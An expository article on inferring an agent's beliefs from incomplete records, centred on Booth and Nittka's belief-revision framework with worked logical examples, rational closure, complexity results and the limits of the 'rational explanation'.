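# Inferring an agent's rationality from incomplete or imperfectly understood observations

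## What it means to infer beliefs and goals from a record

People work out what others believe and want from what they say and do. Researchers in artificial intelligence, philosophy, psychology and economics study a stricter form of this inference, in which an observer has a record of the information an agent received and how it responded, and looks for beliefs and goals that would make sense of those responses. Nearly every method assumes that the agent is rational to some degree. But records are rarely complete, and a missing entry can make a sensible agent look confused or lead the observer to attribute to it beliefs it never held.

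A friend tells Ben that dinner is on Friday, and Ben says it will be at Carla's. An hour later somebody else tells him that dinner is on Friday, and Ben says it won't be at Carla's. An observer who heard only these two exchanges would see Ben draw opposite conclusions from the same news. Between the exchanges, Ben had read a text message saying that dinner can't be at Carla's if it's on Friday, because she is away. Once the observer knows about the message, Ben's answers no longer seem odd. This story adapts a symbolic example from *A Method for Reasoning about Other Agents' Beliefs from Observations* (Nittka and Booth, 2008).

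A gap in the record can also mislead the observer without making the agent look irrational. Dana hears that the museum is open and believes it. She then hears that it is raining, and now believes that the museum is closed. If the observer assumes she heard nothing else, they have to conclude that she was convinced all along that the museum doesn't open in the rain. But if somebody told her in between that the museum was closed, she need not have been convinced of this. The pattern comes from *Reconstructing an Agent's Epistemic State from Observations*, an earlier paper by the same two researchers, Booth and Nittka. It is arguably the worse of the two cases, since nothing in Dana's behaviour shows that a message is missing.

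### The agent, the observer and the record

The agent is whatever the observer wants to understand, such as a person, an animal or a program. The observer cannot inspect the agent's internal workings. In Nittka and Booth's setting, the observer is also passive, using whatever information comes along without asking questions or setting up tests. A belief is something the agent takes to be true, rightly or wrongly, and a goal is a state of affairs it acts to bring about.

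The record is the observer's only evidence. It contains whatever was noted of the inputs the agent received and of what the agent then said, believed or did. Booth and Nittka mention two uses for such records. A machine talking with a person can use one to track what that person believes, and a court may need one because guilt can depend on who knew what, and when.

Booth and Nittka study agents that only receive information and form beliefs. In the 2008 version, each entry in the record has three parts: an input φ, a statement θ that the agent believed after receiving it, and a list D of statements that it did not believe then. Not believing something is weaker than believing the opposite. Someone who has never heard of the dinner believes neither that it is on Friday nor that it isn't.

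A few logical symbols make such records short enough to reason about. Let p stand for "the dinner is on Friday" and q for "the dinner is at Carla's".

| Notation | Meaning | Everyday sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p ∧ q | and | The dinner is on Friday and it is at Carla's. |
| p ∨ q | or (possibly both) | The dinner is on Friday or it is at Carla's. |
| ¬p | not | The dinner is not on Friday. |
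| p → q | if-then; false only when p is true and q is false | If the dinner is on Friday, it is at Carla's. |
| p ∧ q ⊢ p | entailment: whenever the left side is true, so is the right | "It is on Friday and at Carla's" entails "It is on Friday". |
| ⊤ | a tautology, true whatever happens | The dinner is on Friday or it isn't. |
| ⊥ | a contradiction, false whatever happens | The dinner is on Friday and it isn't. |

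Statements are consistent if they can all be true together. "If the dinner is on Friday, it is at Carla's" and "It is not at Carla's" are consistent, because the dinner might be on Saturday. If we add "It is on Friday", the three statements are inconsistent.

Ben's record, without the text message, is ⟨(p, q, ∅), (p, ¬q, ∅)⟩, where ∅ means that the observer noted no non-beliefs. Nittka and Booth show that no agent of the kind they study could have produced it. Their agents give priority to the latest input and reject it only if it contradicts a belief they never give up. Receiving p a second time in a row changes nothing for such an agent, because it either already believes p or rejected it the first time and will reject it again. Ben would therefore have believed both q and ¬q after the first p, which is a contradiction.

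Suppose that the text message, p → ¬q, arrives between the two entries, and that Ben started out believing p → q. After the first p he believes p ∧ q. The message contradicts this, and since Ben favours newer information, he keeps the message and p and drops his old assumption about Fridays. He now believes p ∧ ¬q, and the second mention of Friday changes nothing. Other initial beliefs would also fit the record. Booth and Nittka choose one that assumes as little as possible about the agent and call it the rational explanation.

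Allowing for one missed message explains Ben's apparent irrationality, but missed messages cannot explain every strange record. Booth and Nittka consider an agent that believes the opposite of whatever it hears, so it believes ¬p on hearing p and p on hearing ¬p. To reject both inputs, it would need both ¬p and p among the beliefs it never gives up, and these contradict each other. Adding messages between the two inputs does not help, because each rejection still requires its own permanent belief.

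### Three standards of rationality

The word "rational" covers several standards that an agent can meet or fail separately. One is consistency of belief. Kiesewetter and Worsnip, in *Structural Rationality*, give the example of a person who believes that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that she has overcooked the eggs. Any two of these beliefs are consistent, but all three together are not. A person can have perfectly consistent beliefs and still be wrong about nearly everything.

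Another standard is whether an action suits the agent's goal. Way's *Instrumental Rationality* gives the example of someone who has decided to give up smoking, who would be rational to stop buying cigarettes and irrational to do nothing. Whether an action suits a goal depends on what the agent believes. A smoker who buys a useless herbal remedy because he believes it works is mistaken about the remedy, but his action suits his goal.

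Optimality is a stronger standard, requiring the agent to take the best available action given its goals, information and constraints. A walker who takes the long road to the station does something that serves her goal, but she has not acted optimally if she knows of a shorter road and wants only to get there quickly. A stronger standard lets an observer infer more from a single action, but real agents fall short of it more often. Some models therefore use softmax choice, in which the agent picks better options more often than worse ones but not every time.

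Booth and Nittka's agents don't act, so their rationality means having consistent beliefs and following a fixed rule for updating them on new information. Inferring goals from actions requires assuming that the actions serve the goals at least somewhat, and usually that they are close to optimal.

### Why the observer has to assume some rationality

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, argued that attributing beliefs to an agent is pointless without assuming that the agent is rational. Suppose a mouse sees a cat by the hole on the left and cheese by the hole on the right. We credit it with believing that there is a cat on the left, and that if there is a cat on the left, it had better not go left. We can't predict where the mouse will run from these beliefs unless we also assume that it puts them together. If a creature could hold both beliefs and still walk up to the cat, the beliefs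 would rule out no behaviour.

A second reason is that no single piece of behaviour reveals a belief or a desire separately. Suppose a man is standing under a tree. This suggests that he thinks it is raining, but only if he wants to stay dry. It also suggests that he wants to stay dry, but only if he thinks the tree will shelter him. Asking him helps only if he wants to tell the truth. Dennett addresses this problem by assuming that people generally have the beliefs and desires they ought to have in their circumstances.

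Dennett calls this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. One can also predict a system from its physical make-up or its design, but neither is practical for a person, or for a good chess program one is playing against. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) proposes treating the thing as a rational agent, working out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predicting that it will do whatever best serves those desires given those beliefs. As a working rule, the observer credits the agent with every truth relevant to its interests that its experience has made available to it. The method therefore depends on a record of what the agent has experienced. Dennett notes that we have little patience with "I didn't know the gun was loaded" from someone who was present and awake while it was being loaded, but our grounds for rejecting the excuse are only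 as strong as our evidence that he was there.

To explain an action as optimal, an observer looks for a goal, and for circumstances or beliefs, that would make the action the best thing to do. Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, argue that babies reason in roughly this way. In their experiments, infants watched an animation in which a small circle repeatedly reached a large circle by jumping over a rectangle. The experimenters then removed the rectangle. Infants of nine and twelve months looked longer when the small circle kept jumping than when it took the straight path, which Csibra and Gergely interpret as a sign that the jump no longer made sense to the infants. On their account, a goal explains an action only if the action is the most justifiable way to reach that goal in the situation.

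The explanation depends on the action, the goal and the constraints, and it fails if the observer is mistaken about any of them. An observer who couldn't see the rectangle would have found the jumping pointless from the beginning. If the circle still jumps once the rectangle has gone, an older observer can suppose that the circle believes the rectangle is still there. Csibra and Gergely suggest that children come to attribute false beliefs partly because this lets them keep treating people as rational when the facts alone would not justify what people do.

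This flexibility can go too far. Dennett points out that the lectern in his lecture room could be treated as a perfectly rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The lectern does stay there, but we already knew it would and chose the beliefs and desires to fit, so attributing them to it predicts nothing new. An observer who invents a missed message whenever an agent does something surprising has much the same problem, unless the message also explains something else.

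Dennett observed in 1971 that when a prediction about someone fails, we first suppose that he didn't hear, or didn't see, or doesn't know English, and only later doubt his rationality. The philosopher Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, thinks this is wrong about ordinary life. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little change, Stich assumes that the boy is still bad at sums. He doesn't wonder whether the boy is a cheat or thinks that quarters are worth 23 cents. But Stich concedes that we do look for hidden beliefs and motives when we can't imagine making the mistake ourselves. His example is an employee who has to memorise a short list of emergency rules, one of which is to order an evacuation when a red light flashes. The employee sees the light and remembers the rule but doesn't give the order, and says that it just never occurred to him to do so.

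Stich's argument seems stronger. Whether an observer should first suspect a mistake or a gap in the record depends on how common the mistake is and how likely the gap is, and presuming perfect rationality establishes neither. But the observer still has to presume some rationality. Even an observer who concludes that the boy is bad at sums assumes that he was trying to give the right change and knew what a quarter is worth. The principle of charity, the rule that an interpreter should read a speaker as mostly reasonable, rests on a similar idea.

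### What a complete record would contain

Nittka and Booth call a record complete when it has an entry for every revision input and the observer knows the logical content of every formula in it. A revision input is a piece of information that the agent received during the period and could accept or reject.

A complete record may contain very little about what the agent believed, but what it does contain must be correct. If the observer knows nothing about what the agent believed after an input, the entry for that input has ⊤ in the place for beliefs and an empty list of non-beliefs, and the record still counts as complete. Nittka and Booth also assume that the facts under discussion don't change, that the agent is sincere, and that it doesn't change how it handles new information while the observer is watching.

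The condition on inputs is the hard one to meet, because it amounts to having "kept our eye on" the agent the whole time, as Booth and Nittka put it. An observer can miss an input when noise drowns out a remark, when two people exchange a private message, or when the agent or the observer leaves the room. If the observer talks to the agent in several sessions, the agent may receive other inputs between them. Nittka and Booth expect missing inputs to be the normal case in applications.

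### Five kinds of gap

Suppose the observer now has the text message on record, and on Friday evening Ben rings Carla's doorbell anyway. There are at least five possible explanations.

Somebody may have phoned Ben at six to say that Carla was back. If the observer has no entry for the call, it is a missed input. The record may also show that Ben got a second message, in Portuguese, which the observer can't read. Nittka and Booth distinguish this unknown content from missed inputs, because knowing that a message came but not what it meant is very different from not knowing whether any message came. A phrase the observer doesn't understand can even be informative if it recurs, much as a language learner may recognise an expression before knowing its meaning. Some of the agent's actions may also be unrecorded. Perhaps Ben left two minutes later to carry Carla's folding chairs to the restaurant,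 and the observer, who saw him ring the doorbell but not leave, mistook a stop on the way for his destination.

Or Ben may never have seen the text message because his phone was dead. In that case he saw only part of his world, and a record of what somebody sent him doesn't show what he knew. Finally, he may have read the message, known that the dinner was on Friday, and failed to connect the two. Stich describes an astronaut who can see an asteroid through the window but forgets to allow for its gravity when calculating the settings for his controls. This kind of failure doesn't have to be careless. Stich also imagines Oscar, a safety engineer whose data logically entailed an equation that any competent colleague would have recognised as a sign of danger, but the theorem needed to derive it was proved only six months after the explosion.

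The observer's record is missing the phone call, the meaning of the Portuguese message and the trip with the chairs, all of which better record-keeping would supply. The dead phone and the failure to connect two facts are limits of Ben himself. Even with a careful log of what people send Ben, the observer can't explain the doorbell while still assuming that Ben has all the information and draws every conclusion from it.

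## The best explanation of a complete record of belief changes

If the record has none of these gaps, the observer still has to work out what the agent initially believed, and many different initial beliefs may fit the same record. Booth and Nittka solved this problem exactly for an agent that changes its beliefs by one particular rule.

### How the agent forms its beliefs

The rule comes from Booth (2005), *On the Logic of Iterated Non-prioritised Revision*. An agent's epistemic state, which determines its current beliefs and how it will respond to later inputs, is a pair [ρ, N]. N is the agent's core belief, a statement it never gives up, and ρ is the list of statements it has taken in so far, oldest first. When a new input φ arrives, the agent adds it to the end of ρ and leaves N unchanged, so [ρ, N] ∗ φ = [ρ·φ, N], where ∗ stands for revision and · for appending.

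The agent adds every input to the list, including those it won't believe. It works out its beliefs afterwards, from scratch each time. It starts with N and goes back through the list from newest to oldest, keeping each statement that is consistent with everything it has kept so far and skipping the others. A function f describes this calculation:

- f(β₁) = β₁
- f(βₖ, …, β₁) = βₖ ∧ f(βₖ₋₁, …, β₁), if this is consistent
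- f(βₖ, …, β₁) = f(βₖ₋₁, …, β₁), otherwise

The agent believes f(ρ·N) and everything that follows from it. N stands at the end of the list, so the agent considers it first.

Let p again stand for "the dinner is on Friday" and q for "the dinner is at Carla's". Mira has the core belief ¬p and an empty list. She hears that the dinner is at Carla's, and now believes q ∧ ¬p. Then she hears that if it is at Carla's, it is on Friday (q → p). She starts from ¬p and works backwards through what she has heard. She keeps q → p, but together with ¬p it rules out q, so she skips q and concludes that the dinner is not at Carla's. Finally, she hears that the dinner is on Friday. This contradicts her core belief, so she skips it too, and her beliefs stay the same. This example is from Nittka and Booth.

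Such an agent considers the newest input right after N, so it rejects an input on arrival only if the input conflicts with N. Mira would reject "Friday" as firmly the billionth time as the first. Booth concedes that one might expect repetition to weaken a core belief eventually, but thinks the rule is reasonable when a single source is just repeating itself.

If the agent accepts λ₁ and then hears λ₂, it still believes λ₁ afterwards unless its core belief N entails λ₂ → ¬λ₁, which means that the two inputs can't both be true if N is true. Booth and Nittka call this property Recalcitrance, and an observer can infer core beliefs only because of it. If the agent drops a statement it has just accepted, and the new input doesn't directly contradict that statement, then the agent's core belief must rule out both being true.

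In the classical theory of belief revision, due to Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, an agent accepts every input. Booth's agent can refuse some inputs but otherwise stays close to the classical theory. *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (2025) reports three user studies in which people preferred revisions guided by an explanation of the inconsistency, even when these changed more than seemed necessary. The classical theory did not always capture how they revised their beliefs. An observer who applies Booth's model to a person therefore assumes that the person is sensible and also that they revise their beliefs roughly as the classical theory describes.

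The fixed core is a further restriction, and Booth's opening example shows why it matters. A six-year-old comes home and says that he had lunch at school with King Gustav. His parent dismisses the story, then sees on the news that the King paid a surprise visit to a local school. The parent now has good reason to reconsider. Booth allowed for this with a second type of input that can change the core. Booth and Nittka omit this second type, so in their version an input that contradicts the core has no effect on the agent's beliefs, then or later. Lorini and Schwarzentruber (2022) also divide beliefs into changeable and unchangeable ones, but for groups of agents who also have beliefs about one another's beliefs.

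### When a state explains a record

Each entry in the record is a triple (φ, θ, D) of an input, a belief and a list of non-beliefs. The initial state [ρ, N] explains the record if N is consistent and, after every input, the beliefs that f gives include θ and nothing from D.

Many states usually pass this test. Let r stand for "Tom is coming", and suppose an agent hears "Friday" and believes that the dinner is at Carla's, then hears "at Carla's" and believes that Tom is coming. The record is ⟨(p, q, ∅), (q, r, ∅)⟩. The agent may have been permanently convinced that Tom was coming and assumed that a Friday dinner would be at Carla's, or it may have assumed that a Friday dinner would be at Carla's with Tom there. It may also have had the core belief that the dinner is not on Friday, rejected the first input, and believed the rest all along. Nittka and Booth point out that any record that has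 an explanation has infinitely many, so the observer needs an exact way to pick the one that assumes least.

### Turning several inputs into one

Leo hears that the dinner is on Friday (p) and believes that Tom is coming (r). He then hears that the dinner is at Carla's (q) and believes that it is not on Friday (¬p). His record is ⟨(p, r, ∅), (q, ¬p, ∅)⟩, which is the example Booth and Nittka work through in their first paper.

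The two entries describe Leo in different epistemic states, because the first input had already changed his state when the second arrived. Booth and Nittka translate both entries into facts about his initial state. They can do this because a run of inputs affects the agent's beliefs exactly as one suitably chosen input would. With Bel for the agent's beliefs,

Bel([ρ, N] ∗ φ₁ ∗ … ∗ φᵢ) = Bel([ρ, N] ∗ f(φ₁, …, φᵢ, N)).

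On the left, the agent starts with N and works back through the inputs before reaching ρ. By then it has collected f(φ₁, …, φᵢ, N), and nothing else affects which parts of ρ it keeps. On the right, the agent starts with N and considers the single input. If N is consistent, so is the input, and since the input also entails N, the agent accepts it. The agent therefore reaches ρ having collected the same formula, and the two calculations are identical from there.

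Suppose Leo's core belief is that a Friday dinner can't be at Carla's, p → ¬q. Hearing "Friday" then has the same effect as hearing "Friday and not at Carla's". Hearing "Friday" followed by "at Carla's" has the same effect as hearing "at Carla's and not on Friday", because he has to give up Friday in order to accept the newer input. If λ ⇒ χ means that the agent would believe χ after receiving λ, the record becomes two conditional beliefs that Leo held at the start:

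- p ∧ ¬q ⇒ r
- q ∧ ¬p ⇒ ¬p

The second is trivially true. A non-belief in the record would turn into a conditional belief that he did not hold.

Suppose instead that Leo's core belief is ⊤, so he would accept any consistent input. The same record then becomes p ⇒ r and p ∧ q ⇒ ¬p. The second is impossible, since nobody who accepts that the dinner is on Friday at Carla's can consistently believe that it isn't on Friday. So the translation depends on N, which the observer doesn't know. Booth and Nittka first find the best ρ for a given N and then look for the best N.

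### Rational closure

The record supplies a handful of conditional beliefs, whereas an epistemic state settles what the agent would believe after any input whatever. To fill in the rest, Booth and Nittka use rational closure, a construction from Lehmann and Magidor (1992), in *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?*

Lehmann and Magidor call a complete set of conditional beliefs rational if it obeys several rules. Under the most distinctive of these, rational monotonicity, an agent that would believe γ on learning α, and would not conclude from α that β is false, would also believe γ on learning α and β together. Lehmann and Magidor prove that accepting only the conditionals that belong to every rational completion of the given ones, as a cautious observer might, adds nothing to what the weaker rules already give. The resulting set often violates rational monotonicity itself, so the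 observer has to pick a particular completion.

They describe the choice as a debate between two people, each defending a completion. One attacks by pointing to a conditional that only the other's completion includes. The other can reply by pointing to a conditional about a more usual situation that only the attacker's completion includes. The rational closure is the completion that wins against every rival. Some infinite sets of conditionals have no such completion, but every finite set does, and a record is always finite.

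The calculation sorts the conditionals by how exceptional they are. A conditional is exceptional if the conditionals being tested, read together as plain if-then statements, rule out the situation it is about. In an example that isn't from Leo's record, Tom comes if the dinner is on Friday (p ⇒ r), but doesn't come if it is on Friday at Carla's (p ∧ q ⇒ ¬r). Together these entail that the dinner is not on Friday at Carla's, so the second conditional is exceptional. The calculation then sets the first aside and tests the second by itself. The second alone doesn't rule out its own situation, so nothing exceptional remains and the sorting stops.

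Each stage of the sorting contributes one statement to ρ, the conjunction of the if-then statements still in play, with the last stage first:

ρ = (⊤, (p ∧ q) → ¬r, (p → r) ∧ ((p ∧ q) → ¬r))

An agent with this list considers the strongest statement, on the right, first. When it hears "Friday", it can keep that statement, so it believes that Tom is coming. When it hears "Friday, at Carla's", it has to skip that statement and use the rule for the exceptional case, so it believes that Tom isn't coming.

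Non-beliefs need an extra step, which Booth and J. B. Paris had worked out earlier. If the statements at some stage would lead the agent from λ to a belief it should not have, the observer adds ¬λ at that stage. An agent that learns λ then has to skip that stage and use a weaker one.

Booth and Nittka (2008), in *Reconstructing an Agent’s Epistemic State from Observations about its Beliefs and Non-beliefs*, prove that [ρ, N] explains the record if N is consistent and the leftmost element of ρ is a tautology. If that element isn't a tautology, no list can explain the record with that N.

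### Why there is a single weakest core

A core belief is acceptable if some ρ can be combined with it to explain the record. Leo's record has several acceptable cores, including p → ¬q and ¬p. The second is acceptable because he may have been permanently convinced that the dinner was not on Friday, rejected the first message, and believed all along that Tom was coming. The first attributes less to him because it is logically weaker, meaning that ¬p entails p → ¬q but not the other way round.

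With other records, an observer might find two acceptable cores, neither of which entails the other. Booth and Nittka prove that if N₁ and N₂ are acceptable, so is their disjunction N₁ ∨ N₂, which is weaker than both.

The proof constructs an agent that behaves like one or the other of the two original agents, depending on whether it can add N₁ to its beliefs. Its core belief is N₁ ∨ N₂, and the newest item in its initial list is N₁. After considering its core and the recorded inputs, it tries to add N₁. If it can, it then uses the first agent's list, with each item β stored as "if N₁, then β". If it can't, what it has already accepted excludes N₁, so its core belief commits it to N₂. It then uses the second agent's list, with each item β stored as "if not N₁, then β". After every recorded input, its beliefs therefore match those of one of the original agents. Both of those agents fit the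 record, so the new one does too.

The language has finitely many basic statements, so there are only finitely many acceptable cores that differ in meaning. Joining them all with "or" gives the weakest acceptable core, which every other one entails. Booth and Nittka write it N∨(o), where o is the record. If an input contradicts this core, it contradicts every acceptable core, so the agent would reject it under every explanation. We can therefore safely conclude that the agent would reject the input, provided the record is complete and the agent follows the rule.

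But not every stronger core is acceptable. The statement "the dinner is not at Carla's" also entails p → ¬q, but if that were his core belief, Leo would have rejected the second message and kept believing that the dinner was on Friday.

### The algorithm on Leo's record

The rational explanation combines the weakest acceptable core with the ρ that rational closure gives for it. Since the observer doesn't know the weakest core in advance, the algorithm approaches it from below:

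1. Start with N = ⊤.
2. Calculate ρ by rational closure for the current N.
3. If the leftmost element of ρ is a tautology, stop. Otherwise add that element to N and go back to step 2.

With N = ⊤, Leo's record becomes p ⇒ r and p ∧ q ⇒ ¬p. As if-then statements, these are p → r and (p ∧ q) → ¬p, and the second is equivalent to p → ¬q. Only the second conditional is exceptional, and it remains exceptional by itself because it rules out p ∧ q, its own antecedent. The sorting therefore stops with p → ¬q as the leftmost element of ρ. This formula is not a tautology, and it becomes the new core.

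With N = p → ¬q, the record becomes p ∧ ¬q ⇒ r and q ∧ ¬p ⇒ ¬p, as before. Neither is exceptional, so nothing is left for the second stage and the leftmost element is ⊤. The algorithm stops with

ρ = (⊤, (p ∧ ¬q) → r), N = p → ¬q.

Leo was permanently convinced that a Friday dinner can't be at Carla's, and he initially assumed that Tom would come to a Friday dinner held somewhere else. We can check this by applying f before the first input and after each one.

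| Moment | Leo's beliefs | In words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | p → (¬q ∧ r) | If it is on Friday, it is not at Carla's and Tom is coming. |
| After "it is on Friday" | p ∧ ¬q ∧ r | It is on Friday, not at Carla's, and Tom is coming. |
| After "it is at Carla's" | q ∧ ¬p | It is at Carla's and not on Friday. |

The second row includes r and the third includes ¬p, as the record requires. Leo has no opinion about Tom at the end, because in this explanation his only reason for expecting Tom was that the dinner was on Friday and somewhere else.

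The algorithm never strengthens the core more than necessary, because Booth and Nittka show that every acceptable core entails each statement the algorithm adds. Each addition makes the core strictly stronger, which can happen only finitely many times in a finite language. The algorithm stops at the first core that passes the test.

Non-beliefs can lead to less obvious conclusions. Nadia hears that the dinner is on Friday (p) and believes that Tom is coming (r). She then hears that it is at Carla's (q) and no longer believes that Tom is coming. Finally, she hears that Carla is away (s) and believes that the dinner isn't at Carla's. This record, ⟨(p, r, ∅), (q, ⊤, {r}), (s, ¬q, ∅)⟩, is from the 2008 paper with some letters changed, and explaining it takes three rounds. The resulting core is that the dinner can't be at Carla's if she is away, as one would expect. But Nadia must also have assumed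 at the start that a Friday dinner would not be at Carla's. Otherwise the second message would have been consistent with her beliefs, and an agent of this kind would have added it without giving up its belief about Tom. By the end she expects Tom again, because her apparent reason for doubting that he would come has gone.

### In what sense the explanation is best

If the observer extends the record into the future or the past, the weakest core can only stay the same or become stronger. Booth and Nittka call these properties Right Monotony (for the future) and Left Monotony (for the past). An observer who has concluded that Leo will never believe there is a Friday dinner at Carla's won't have to withdraw this conclusion because of anything that came before or after the record. The guarantee covers only additions at the ends of the record, because an input missed in the middle can make the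 core belief unnecessary, as happened with Dana and the museum.

An observer whose method attributes more to the agent may have to withdraw a conclusion when the record grows. Suppose the observer concludes from Leo's two entries that his core belief is ¬p. Leo then hears again that the dinner is on Friday, and believes it. An agent with the core p → ¬q could do this, so the longer record has an explanation. But no explanation of it can have a core that entails ¬p, so the observer has to give up the conclusion. Booth and Nittka use this argument to prove that N∨ is the only method that always returns an acceptable core when one exists, returns a consistent answer only when an acceptable core exists, and satisfies Right Monotony. Left Monotony could replace Right Monotony here, because each implies the other given the first two conditions.

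The initial list ρ is "best" in a more limited sense, only among lists that explain the record with the same core belief. Booth and Nittka prove that, of these lists, the one from rational closure gives the agent the weakest initial beliefs. Among the lists that give those same initial beliefs, it gives the weakest beliefs after the first input, and so on through the record. Because this comparison gives priority to earlier beliefs, it doesn't guarantee the fewest beliefs at every step.

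Different lists may lead to the same beliefs throughout the record. Suppose the observer knows only that the agent heard "Friday" and believed that the dinner was at Carla's. The single assumption p → q accounts for this. So does a longer list with p ∧ ¬q ∧ r in front of that assumption, since the agent would skip the extra statement both before and after hearing "Friday". If the agent later hears that the dinner is on Friday but not at Carla's, only the longer list leads it to believe that Tom is coming, although nothing in the record suggests this. A second theorem shows that rational closure avoids such unsupported beliefs, because among lists that fit the record equally well, its list predicts the fewest beliefs after any further input.

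If the agent in the same short record next hears that the dinner isn't on Friday, the rational explanation predicts that it will give up any view on whether the dinner is at Carla's, on the assumption that "Friday" was its only reason for having one. If it hears instead that the dinner isn't both on Friday and at Carla's, the explanation predicts that it will still believe the dinner is on Friday, which somebody told it, and stop believing the dinner is at Carla's, which it inferred.

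Booth and Nittka's method attributes as little as possible to the agent, but other methods make a different choice. They compare theirs with belief extrapolation, in which Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Lang reconstruct the history of a changing world by assuming as little change as possible. Under the usual version of extrapolation, reports of p, then q, then r imply that all three were true throughout. If an agent hears and accepts the same three statements in turn, the rational explanation includes each belief only after the agent has heard the corresponding statement. This seems right for beliefs, since a fact can be true for a long time before anybody tells the agent about it. But a rational explanation can still be wrong about some of the agent's beliefs, even when the record is complete and accurate.

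### What the calculation costs

Each round of the algorithm needs only a polynomial number of satisfiability tests, which check whether a set of statements is consistent. The number of rounds is a bigger problem, because it can grow exponentially with the number of claims the agent hears. Booth and Nittka give the example of an agent that hears a series of unrelated claims and, after the last one, believes that all of them are false. The algorithm finds a simple core belief, that every claim is false, but it does so by excluding one combination of true and false claims per round until only the combination with every claim false is left. Ten claims take 1,024 rounds and twenty take more than a million.

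The algorithm doesn't reliably indicate how hard the underlying problems are, because someone who guessed the right core in this example could check it quickly. Booth and Nittka place these problems in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which classifies problems by what a computer could do with a satisfiability solver.

| Question | Complexity |
| --- | --- |
| Does this state explain the record? | Δ₂ᵖ-complete |
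| Is this core belief acceptable? | Δ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does the record have any explanation? | in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Is this the weakest acceptable core? | in Π₂ᵖ |

Problems in Δ₂ᵖ can be solved with polynomially many calls to the solver, and "complete" means that these two are as hard as any problem in that class. For a problem in Σ₂ᵖ, every "yes" answer has a short proof that can be checked with such calls. Here, the proof is a suitable core belief. For a problem in Π₂ᵖ, every "no" answer has such a proof, for example an acceptable core that doesn't entail the proposed one. Booth and Nittka left open whether the last two problems are complete for their classes.

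### Records with no explanation

An agent that believes the opposite of whatever it hears would need a self-contradictory core belief. Given this agent's record, ⟨(p, ¬p, ∅), (¬p, p, ∅)⟩, the algorithm produces the contradiction in the first round. The two conditional beliefs are p ⇒ ¬p and ¬p ⇒ p, which as if-then statements are equivalent to ¬p and p. Both conditionals are therefore exceptional, and the leftmost element of ρ and the new core are both contradictions.

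In their first paper, Booth and Nittka still counted this as a trivial explanation, in which the agent believes everything all the time. By 2008 they preferred to say that the record has no explanation rather than call the agent inconsistent. The change also suits records that include non-beliefs, because an agent that believes everything has no non-beliefs.

A more ordinary record also has no explanation. Somebody hears that the dinner is on Friday and afterwards believes neither that it is nor that it isn't, which is written ⟨(p, ⊤, {p, ¬p})⟩. Booth and Nittka's agents can't do this. Once p is on the list, the agent considers it in every later calculation. It either keeps p or skips it because what it has already kept entails ¬p, so from then on it always has an opinion about p. *Beyond the Rational Explanation* (2005), in which Booth and Nittka first added non-beliefs to the record, describes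 the framework as only partially satisfactory for this purpose.

When the algorithm reports that a record has no explanation, the observer learns only that the agent did not follow this rule, not that it was irrational. An agent can sensibly suspend judgement about a stranger's remark, or even believe the opposite of everything a known liar says. The model cannot take the speaker into account, because each input is a statement with no indication of who made it.

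## How far the best explanation can be trusted

The rational explanation fills in whatever the observer didn't note about the agent's beliefs. Nittka and Booth give examples in which most of what it fills in is wrong, even though the record is complete and the agent follows the assumed rule exactly.

### Wrong conclusions from complete records

Let p, q and r again stand for "the dinner is on Friday", "the dinner is at Carla's" and "Tom is coming". Petra believes that the dinner is on Friday. She hears that it isn't, and the observer doesn't learn what she believes after that. She then hears that Tom is coming if and only if the dinner is not on Friday, and believes that Tom is coming or the dinner is on Friday. With ↔ for "if and only if", her record is ⟨(⊤, p, ∅), (¬p, ⊤, ∅), (r ↔ ¬p, r ∨ p, ∅)⟩. The first input, the tautology ⊤, gives her no information and is there only to record her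 existing belief.

In the rational explanation, Petra's core belief is ⊤ and she merely assumes that the dinner is on Friday. When somebody contradicts this assumption, she drops it and comes to believe that the dinner is not on Friday and that Tom is coming. But her core belief could instead be that the dinner is on Friday, in which case she rejected the news and now believes that the dinner is on Friday and that Tom isn't coming. Her last recorded belief, r ∨ p, is compatible with both possibilities. If the second is true, the explanation describes Petra's beliefs correctly only until she hears the news.

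A core belief can also mislead the observer without causing the agent to reject anything. Viktor hears first that the dinner is on Friday, then that it is at Carla's, and believes each report when he hears it. Finally he hears that Tom is coming if and only if the dinner is on Friday, and the observer notes no reaction. The rational explanation gives Viktor no initial beliefs. Suppose he actually has the core belief that a dinner at Carla's can't be on Friday.

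| Moment | Predicted beliefs | Viktor's actual beliefs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | none | not both on Friday and at Carla's |
| After "it is on Friday" | on Friday | on Friday, not at Carla's |
| After "it is at Carla's" | on Friday, at Carla's | at Carla's, not on Friday |
| After "Tom is coming if and only if it is on Friday" | on Friday, at Carla's, Tom is coming | at Carla's, not on Friday, Tom isn't coming |

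Leo had the same core belief, which the observer discovered because Leo was on record as no longer believing in Friday. Viktor changed his mind in the same way, but the observer noted only that he believed what he had just heard.

Predictions can be wrong even when the explanation has the agent's core belief right. Hugo hears that the dinner is on Friday (p) and believes that it is at Carla's (q). He then hears that Tom is coming (r), and again the observer notes no reaction. The rational explanation has the core belief ⊤ and the initial assumption p → q, so the observer predicts that Hugo still believes the dinner is at Carla's. Suppose that his core belief is indeed ⊤, but his initial list is (¬q, q ∧ ¬r). He assumes that the dinner is at Carla's without Tom and, failing that, that it is somewhere else. When he hears that Tom is coming, he has to skip the whole of q ∧ ¬r, including the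 part about Carla's. He then assumes ¬q and so believes that the dinner is not at Carla's, contrary to the prediction.

This doesn't contradict the optimality theorem for ρ. If the core is right, the agent holds the predicted initial beliefs, but it may hold others too. If it does, the theorem guarantees nothing about what it believes later. Hugo's initial belief, q ∧ ¬r, was stronger than the predicted p → q, so the guarantee didn't apply to his later beliefs.

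### Conclusions that hold under every explanation

Nittka and Booth call it safe to conclude that an agent believed ψ at a given point if the agent believes ψ at that point under every explanation of the record. It is safe to conclude that the agent did not believe ψ at that point if it does so under no explanation. Even when it is safe to conclude that the agent believed ψ, ψ itself may be false.

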